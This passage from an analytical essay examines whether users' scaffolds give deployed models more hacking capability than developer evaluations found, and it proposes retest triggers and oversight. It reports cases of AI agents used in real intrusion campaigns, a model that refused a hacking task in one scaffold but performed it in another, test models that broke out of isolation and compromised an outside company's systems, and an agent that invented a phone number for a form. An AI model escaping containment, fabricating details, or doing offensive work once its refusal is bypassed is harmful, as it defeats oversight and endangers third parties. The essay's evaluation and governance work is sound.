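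On the last premise, the effects of scaffolds and budgets are hard to separate because some scaffolds use far more tokens than others. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compares two models in three public scaffolds on 50 tasks. Tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40, while pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points. A user's success might therefore come from a scaffold that uses more tokens. To rule this out, someone has to run both scaffolds with the same budget.

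### The campaign disclosed in November 2025

Anthropic confirmed that GTG-1002, the Chinese state-sponsored group, broke into a handful of organisations, which is good evidence that users completed a task. But Anthropic's account names only Claude Code, not the model version. When Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September 2025, its most recent system card was for Opus 4.1, released in August.

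Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* contains little about hacking. The company ran only some of its cyber tests because its safety policy set no formal threshold for cyber abilities. It arranged no new outside tests because it considered the model a small improvement on Opus 4. Opus 4.1 solved 18 of 35 tasks from Cybench, a public set of capture-the-flag challenges, at least once in 30 attempts, while Opus 4 solved 16.

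The earlier card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 is more informative. Opus 4 solved two of four challenges that involved attacking several machines on a network, and Sonnet 4 solved one. Anthropic also tested Opus 4 on three ranges of 25 to 50 machines using Incalmo, the expert-built scaffold by Singer and colleagues. Opus 4 generally did better than Sonnet 3.7 on these ranges, but the card gives no success rates for them. Anthropic concluded that the models did not show "catastrophically risky capabilities" in cyber.

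That conclusion is much weaker than the claim that the models couldn't break into a company with expert help. Anthropic had tested Opus 4 with an expert's scaffold, and one of the threats it considered was an elite group using such a scaffold to run many attacks in parallel. So, at least on the published results, the evaluation did not indicate that the model couldn't do the task.

GTG-1002's scaffold may have helped. Irregular's *From Scripts to Strategy* describes outside tests in which Opus 4 solved 31 of 48 challenges and Sonnet 4 solved 25. Both models struggled to keep to a long plan "without extensive scaffolding". In one run, Sonnet 4 couldn't save a script because a folder was missing. It created the folder, then abandoned the script and tried something else. GTG-1002's framework gave sub-agents small jobs and kept track of progress, which should reduce this kind of failure. But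 the testers had already identified this as a weakness that a scaffold might fix, rather than a missing ability.

Claude did only part of the decisive work. It carried out most of the tactical steps, but people approved the move to exploitation and had to check its reports for false claims. We don't know whether the scaffold was the deciding factor, because nobody has published the group's token budget or run Anthropic's test scaffold against similar targets.

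### A vulnerability-research group in 2026

GTG-10007, the Chinese-speaking group that looked for flaws in security products, provides better evidence about the model's contribution. Its agents used conventional analysis tools, but these don't form hypotheses or write exploits by themselves, so the model probably did the decisive work.

Anthropic says the group confirmed the new vulnerabilities in the group's own laboratory but doesn't mention confirmation by the vendor. The task was therefore probably completed, but this is less certain than it would be with a published fix. The report again names only the model families (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus).

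Without knowing the model version, nobody can choose the right system card, and some of the candidates score too high to show what the model can't do. *Cybench*, a web page that summarizes Anthropic's results on the benchmark of the same name, gives success rates per attempt of 89% for Opus 4.5, 96% for Sonnet 4.6 and 100% for Opus 4.6. A perfect score doesn't predict success at finding an unknown flaw in a security product either, because that is much harder than these challenges. Showing that users had passed the evaluated level would require a test in which the same model failed on a comparable product.

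The effect of the scaffold is also hard to separate from the effect of the budget. The agents worked around the clock and made thousands of calls to one analysis tool, which is probably far more work than a test with a low token cap allows. The group may have found its vulnerabilities mainly because its agents searched for so long.

None of the cyber cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report can be used to test the scores of the company's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, because it found no malicious cyber activity on them. Attackers did want better models, and the criminal who attacked about thirty AI companies tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased version of Claude, without success.

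### A company's claim about GPT-5

XBOW, the company whose agent topped an American bug-hunting ranking, has claimed to get more hacking capability from a model than the developer's tests found. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 performed about as well as its predecessor o3 on hacking tasks and could not solve any of the company's cyber ranges unaided. In August 2025, de Moor and Ziegler reported that putting GPT-5 into XBOW's scaffold raised the pass rate on an internal benchmark from 55% to 79%. The agent also broke into nearly twice as many live targets in bug-bounty programmes in the same limited time.

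In this case the model is known. XBOW kept its scaffold and replaced a combination of Claude Sonnet and Gemini with GPT-5, so the improvement must have come mostly from the new model. But showing that users have passed the evaluated level would require the opposite comparison, keeping GPT-5 and replacing OpenAI's scaffold with XBOW's. The tasks also aren't comparable, because XBOW's agents look for flaws in web applications, whereas OpenAI's ranges require an attack across a network.

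XBOW sells the scaffold, so it has a reason to emphasise the scaffold's effect. Irregular, the outside evaluator, concluded in *Evaluating GPT-5's Cybersecurity Capabilities* that the model was not yet a dependable offensive tool. Both could be right, since they used different scaffolds and tasks.

XBOW's result suggests that a test in one scaffold can miss a new model's advantage. The company had got little benefit from o3, which OpenAI's tests rated about equal to GPT-5. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how similarly different scaffolds rank the same models. The reliability score was 0.85 on one benchmark but only 0.15 on another, where changing the scaffold could substantially change which models appeared best.

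### The decisive experiment

A developer could test the argument directly by rebuilding a scaffold it has seen in use. It would run the rebuilt scaffold and its original test scaffold on the same tasks, with the same model version, safeguards and budget. The tasks should be held out, meaning nobody used them to train the model or improve either scaffold. The model version has to match because, as Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found, a scaffold that helps one model may hinder another.

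The developer should run both scaffolds at the original test budget and at the users' budget. The table gives invented success rates.

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original test scaffold | 20% | 45% |
| Rebuilt user scaffold | 22% | 60% |

Users who spend 50 million tokens succeed 60% of the time, compared with the published score of 20%. Their rebuilt scaffold accounts for 15 of the 40 extra percentage points, and the larger budget alone would have raised the original scaffold's score by the other 25. Under the developer's usual token cap, the rebuilt scaffold adds only 2 points, so a developer that compared the scaffolds only under that cap would wrongly conclude that users had built nothing useful.

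To distinguish 45% from 60% reliably, the developer would need about 170 independent runs with each scaffold. If each run cost $168, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra's solutions of Zero Energy, the 340 runs would cost about $57,000. A large developer could afford that, although failed runs that use their whole budget could cost more. Writing enough new tasks would probably cost more than the runs, since repeated runs on a few tasks show little about performance on other tasks.

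The developer should also compare the scaffolds task by task, because one with a lower average may still solve something the other can't. A third set of runs with an ordinary coding agent would help too. *Baselines Before Architecture* (2026) points out that if a general coding agent matches a specialised penetration-testing system using the same model, the specialised design contributes less than its score suggests.

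### The nearest published comparisons

No developer or institute appears to have published this experiment with a scaffold recovered from real attacks. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) comes close for software tasks. It compares Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, a simple loop that METR uses for testing. It also compares GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, a METR scaffold in which sub-agents propose and rate actions before each step.

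The token budget was the same for both scaffolds in each pair, and neither product gave a significantly longer time horizon than the test scaffold. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat its test scaffold in 50.7% of the samples and Codex did so in 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times as many tokens barely changed the result. These findings are good evidence against assuming that a popular product must outperform a simple test scaffold, but weaker evidence about scaffolds that experts build specifically for hacking.

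Scaffolds can make a large difference, judging by *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026), which ran one mid-level model in five scaffolds on 33 Cybench challenges. Claude Code and Codex each solved 15, a simple scaffold called GCAI and one other each solved 10, and CAI, a framework designed for security work, solved 7. But GCAI solved two challenges that both Claude Code and Codex failed.

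Each scaffold had the same time limit, but total spending ranged from $727 for CAI, which had a $10 cap per run, to $5,122 for Claude Code. Codex matched Claude Code at a third of the cost, so spending doesn't fully explain the results. When four scaffolds worked in parallel and shared their findings, they solved 19 challenges, though this put four agents on each challenge. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops both the model and CAI.

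*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) has the most realistic comparison. GPT-5 outperformed half of the human testers when it ran in a scaffold called ARTEMIS, but only two of them when it ran in Codex. The agents used the same virtual machine as the people, and ARTEMIS and Codex received the same instructions. This is strong evidence that a specialised scaffold can get much more from a model on a real network, but OpenAI's published score came from a different scaffold.

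The gaps between scaffolds may be getting smaller on other tasks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on a coding benchmark ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while scores for Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Newer models may need less help from the scaffold, or the benchmark may leave them less room to improve.

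### Obstacles to rebuilding a scaffold

Most of a scaffold's code never reaches the developer, so a rebuilt version that does no better than the test scaffold may be a poor copy. Copying a lawful customer's scaffold would also mean using that customer's private work, probably without permission. Public frameworks avoid both problems, and the developer could ask vetted testers to lend their scaffolds. The developer would have to keep a rebuilt criminal scaffold secret, because publishing it would give other attackers a working tool.

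Saved notes can contaminate the test. GTG-10007's agents used a growing collection of notes about vulnerabilities. If the developer leaves these in the rebuilt scaffold, they may contain answers to the test tasks, but deleting them removes part of what made the group effective. Newly written tasks would let the developer keep the notes without contaminating the test. They would also avoid the problem with GCAI, which a model had repeatedly rewritten, keeping only versions that scored better on Cybench tasks.

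Safeguards can make one scaffold look more skilled than another. In the penetration-testing comparison, Claude Sonnet 4 refused the task in Claude Code but carried it out in ARTEMIS. A user who switches to ARTEMIS therefore gains capability. But if the original evaluators tested the model with safeguards off, this difference doesn't show that ARTEMIS exceeded their score. Running both scaffolds with safeguards on and then off would show whether the gain comes from better hacking or fewer refusals.

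Realistic tests without safeguards carry risks. AISI ran an evaluation with internet access and with the developers' cyber classifiers turned off, to match what a capable attacker could do. On 28 July, its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, an anonymity network. Testing on an isolated network is safer, but a scaffold that relies on searching the web may do worse there than it did in real use.

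The rebuilt scaffold will also run without the person who normally operates it. METR found that GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help to a user who wasn't there. A scaffold designed around human approval may therefore fail when run alone but work well for its owner. The developer could randomly assign professional testers to the two scaffolds and record every time they intervene, but the result would depend on how skilled the testers were and how well they knew each scaffold.

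### Open-world evaluations

Kapoor and colleagues propose another way to connect tests with use, which they call open-world evaluations. Researchers give an agent a few long, realistic tasks, often on live services. People can help the agent past incidental obstacles, and the researchers study the logs closely instead of relying on one score. The aim is to learn what an agent can do under favourable conditions before that ability becomes common.

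In the first experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, using a public scaffold called OpenClaw. The agent built and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People intervened five times. Four interventions were necessary because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The other was avoidable because the agent already had the login details it needed but had lost track of them.

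The logs also contained details that a pass mark would have hidden. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's form. It spent only $25 of the roughly $1,000 total on building and submitting the app, and almost all the rest on checking whether Apple had replied. An agent can evidently improve part of its own scaffold during a run, since this one began handing these checks to sub-agents and shortened its notes without being told to. These changes cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

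The equivalent for hacking would be an authorised penetration test of a real company. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that evaluators define the ability they are measuring, do practice runs, monitor the agent live, record each intervention, publish the logs and report the cost. A company would probably not let evaluators publish logs that describe its weaknesses, but an independent reviewer could read them. Such a test could provide good evidence that an agent completed a realistic task and did the decisive work itself.

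It would be much less useful for showing that the scaffold made the difference. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that differences between runs can exceed differences between agents when there are only a few runs. A single success is also weak evidence of reliability. Repeating the test later wouldn't be a clean comparison either, because the company may have fixed the flaws and the agent may find new information online.

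## When a deployment signal should prompt a new evaluation

A developer doesn't have to prove that users have passed the evaluated level before it tests a model again. A retest only produces information, so it can be worth running on evidence far too weak to justify withdrawing the model or banning customers. It is worth its cost if

chance of finding a gain × harm prevented by finding it now > cost of the retest.

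Suppose a retest costs $100,000, and finding a dangerous gain now instead of in six months would prevent $10 million of damage. The developer should then retest if it thinks there is more than a 1% chance of finding such a gain.

Retesting carries security risks as well as financial costs, so developers have a good reason not to retest every time a deployment signal changes. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cyber evaluations in which models with reduced safeguards got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

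### Re-evaluation rules in current frameworks

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. The July 2026 version of the policy was still the latest Anthropic listed in December. Each report must include capability evaluation results, but the policy doesn't require new tests of models already deployed. Between reports, Anthropic publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy doesn't list a better scaffold for an existing model as a reason for an extra analysis.

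The policy's capability thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None covers cyberattacks, so a gain in hacking ability alone wouldn't cross any of them. The October 2024 version had a more measurable rule, which has no equivalent in the current policy. It called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements made after training.

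In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to testing with the best scaffolds available at the time. It treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, monitors new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed". The framework doesn't give a number for how much better a technique must be to prompt a reassessment. It applies again when OpenAI significantly changes how it offers a model, for example by releasing the weights, but users building their own scaffolds doesn't count as such a change. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would revise the framework.

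OpenAI can reassess a model quickly when it considers the matter urgent. On 7 August 2026, it determined that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company had concluded by 1 September, after further evaluations, that the model did have them. But this was before release, when the company controlled nearly everything about how people used the model.

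OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework also describes how the company follows the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI says it will update a model's safety report if it has reasonable grounds to believe its case for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". Its examples are further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, riskier uses or integrations, and a serious incident. For its most capable models, it decides every six months whether to update the report. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risks have materially changed.

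This account gives no numerical threshold for "materially". OpenAI can also skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, but it may not know whether they have until it tests the model with newer scaffolds. A developer that doesn't look for gains could sincerely report none. OpenAI already commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its case for accepting a risk would no longer hold, and it could include a numerical trigger among them.

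Google relies on early-warning evaluations, which should raise an alarm before a model reaches a critical capability level. The margin between the alarm and the critical level leaves room for later scaffolds, as long as they improve the model by no more than that margin. Google DeepMind (2025) describes these tests as the core of a wider risk assessment, and in April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some domains. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, concludes that this version is an improvement but still depends on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

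### How much data a telemetry trigger needs

Suppose a developer decides to retest when users' success rate on one type of task doubles from 5% to 10%. It compares two periods at the usual 5% significance level, so if nothing has changed, chance will produce an apparent change 5% of the time. It also wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. The number of runs it needs in each period is about

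(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution for this significance level and power. For 5% and 10%, the answer is about 430 comparable runs.

The formula assumes independent runs, but one actor's runs share a scaffold, an operator and often a target. If each actor makes m runs, and the correlation between two runs by the same actor is ρ, the developer has to multiply the required number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 runs per actor and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 6.7, so the developer needs about 2,900 runs from about 145 actors in each period.

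An imperfect judge further increases the number of runs needed. The judge from the earlier example would turn these rates into 9.3% and 13.5%, so the developer would need about 5,800 runs if the correlation stayed at 0.3.

Expert use may never supply this much data. If the correlation between one actor's runs is 0.3, that actor provides no more information than 3.3 independent runs (1 divided by 0.3), however many runs they make. Ten expert groups working around the clock for a year would provide at most as much information as 33 independent runs, and the developer would need at least 130 groups. Following the same groups through both periods would help, because lasting differences between them would cancel out, but ten groups would still be a small sample.

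One verified case may deserve more weight than a trend. Suppose the testers' agent would succeed at a hard task once in 1,000 attempts, and an expert group with its own scaffold succeeds within 20. The group would have had about a 2% chance of doing so with the testers' scaffold, but would almost certainly have succeeded with one that works on 30% of attempts. The success is thus about 50 times as likely if the group has the better scaffold.

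This argument is much weaker if the developer picked the case out of many attempts. If 500 groups had each tried 20 times with the testers' scaffold, luck alone would have produced about ten successes. But testers can try to reproduce a verified case because it comes with a particular target and sometimes the scaffold, whereas with a trend they first have to work out what to reproduce.

### Calendar, telemetry and public scaffolds

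A developer on a fixed calendar retests on set dates, whatever the evidence. If the interval is six months, the next test comes on average three months after a gain that appears at a random time. Rounds that find nothing new count as false alarms. Outsiders can easily check, without customer data, whether the developer kept to the schedule.

A shorter interval reduces the delay but can make the tests worse. Anthropic's first policy set an interval of three months, and one round finished three days late while staff improved their elicitation. Anthropic (2026) says it then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques, such as choosing the best of several answers. Testing on time is of little use if testers reuse last year's scaffold, because they will miss any gain from a new one.

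A telemetry trigger can respond sooner, and it is the only one of the three that might detect a private scaffold. It will also produce false alarms. If nothing changes, a test at the 5% level will show a false rise in 2.5% of comparisons and a false fall in another 2.5%. A developer that checks ten task types every month makes 120 comparisons a year, so it should expect about three false rises a year.

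Changes in access can also increase the amount of hacking seen in real use, even when the models' capability hasn't changed. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access that give vetted security professionals the company's most capable models with fewer blocking classifiers, while its generally available models block most cyber work. After widening such a programme, a developer should compare only accounts whose access stayed the same.

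Telemetry triggers also miss a lot. With 100 independent runs in each period instead of 430, the developer would detect a doubling from 5% to 10% only about 27% of the time. The developer would also miss experts who split their work between accounts or use stolen keys, and it gets no telemetry from open-weight models on private machines.

The developer can also retest when a new public scaffold outperforms the one it tested with. It would compare the two as in the rebuilt-scaffold experiment, and might retest if the new scaffold's success rate is at least 10 percentage points higher. If the old scaffold succeeds 30% of the time, detecting a 10-point gain takes about 350 independent runs with each scaffold. The developer can pay for these runs itself instead of waiting for users to make them.

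Trying many scaffolds also produces false alarms. Suppose 20 new scaffolds are exactly as good as the tested one, and the developer runs each 100 times. The best of the 20 will typically score about 38% or 39% by luck, close to the trigger. Rerunning the top scorer on new tasks would expose most such cases, as well as scaffolds whose builders had tuned them to a public benchmark. The trigger will miss private scaffolds and gains that depend on a skilled operator. It also can't work on a test that the old scaffold already passes every time.

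Running a new evaluation when either trigger fires misses fewer gains but causes more false alarms. Suppose that over six months, a telemetry trigger misses 70% of real gains and a public-scaffold trigger misses 40%. If the misses are independent, both triggers miss only 28% of gains. If the triggers have a 25% and a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 33%. The misses probably aren't independent, since both triggers would miss a private scaffold around an open-weight model, so the share of gains missed by both would be higher than 28%.

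It is probably best to let either trigger start a short, inexpensive test, and to run a full evaluation if that test suggests a gain. OpenAI's lighter tests could serve as the short test. Even weak evidence of a gain should be enough to continue, because a few dozen runs can easily miss a gain of 10 points. If a verified case was very unlikely given the old evaluation's results, it should lead straight to a full evaluation. A scheduled test every six months would catch some gains that the other triggers missed, and would provide the repeated evaluations that Redwood's argument for an upper bound depends on.

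### Who can check the result

A developer that chooses the trigger, reads the data and decides whether to retest can also explain away a signal that would delay its next product. Current frameworks give outsiders limited ways to notice this. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for third-party evaluations if the company decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing and if such evaluations are "available and feasible". Anthropic must obtain an external review of a Risk Report if the trust that helps govern the company asks for one. Otherwise, it must do so only if the report covers a model that crosses its automated-research threshold and omits information that readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers see a nearly complete report, but the policy doesn't guarantee them access to telemetry.

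METR (2025) includes independent external evaluators under monitoring after release in its template for a safety framework. To check whether a developer responded properly to a signal, such evaluators would need to see:

- the model version, scaffold, budget, safeguards and logs of the original evaluation;
- the numbers of runs, actors and successes for each task type and period, with the judge's measured error rates;
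- the dates on which the developer changed its access rules, safeguards, products or judge;
- every alarm, including those the developer dismissed, and its reasons for dismissing them.

They would also have to check some runs they chose at random, since a developer that chose the sample could leave out unfavorable runs.

Customers may reasonably object that they didn't agree to let strangers read their source code. Evaluators need only counts for most of the list, and Anthropic has already let outside researchers design studies without seeing the conversations. Evaluators could check the random sample inside the developer's systems, using logs from customers who had consented. This sample would probably underrepresent attackers, who have little reason to consent.

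Some customers don't want the developer to keep their data. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse. A similar system could count successes without storing the logs. But nobody could later rescore those runs with a better judge, so the developer would have to measure the judge's errors at the time.

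Attackers who knew the exact trigger could stay below it, and a leaked scaffold would give them a working tool. Developers can limit both risks by showing the details to vetted evaluators alone and publishing only the date of each alarm, the response and the result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows that some openness about monitoring is possible. It includes an appendix on how the company monitors internal use of its models, with sections on evaluations of that monitoring and on its limitations.

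Developers also have commercial reasons to object, since monitoring is expensive. OpenAI estimates that the system it uses on its own training and evaluation runs adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored. That system is meant to catch individual dangerous actions. Estimating a success rate would take less compute, because a developer can do it from a few thousand sampled runs. A sample that small would miss most of the few expert users, so the developer would still have to follow up outside reports of unusual successes.

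Usage figures can also reveal trade secrets. Anthropic's rules for external reviewers partly address this. They bar reviewers with a financial interest in the company and require confidentiality, but otherwise let reviewers publish their concerns. A developer that reports its alarms may still lose customers to a rival that doesn't report its own. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by requiring every developer of comparable models to register its triggers in advance and report each time one goes off.
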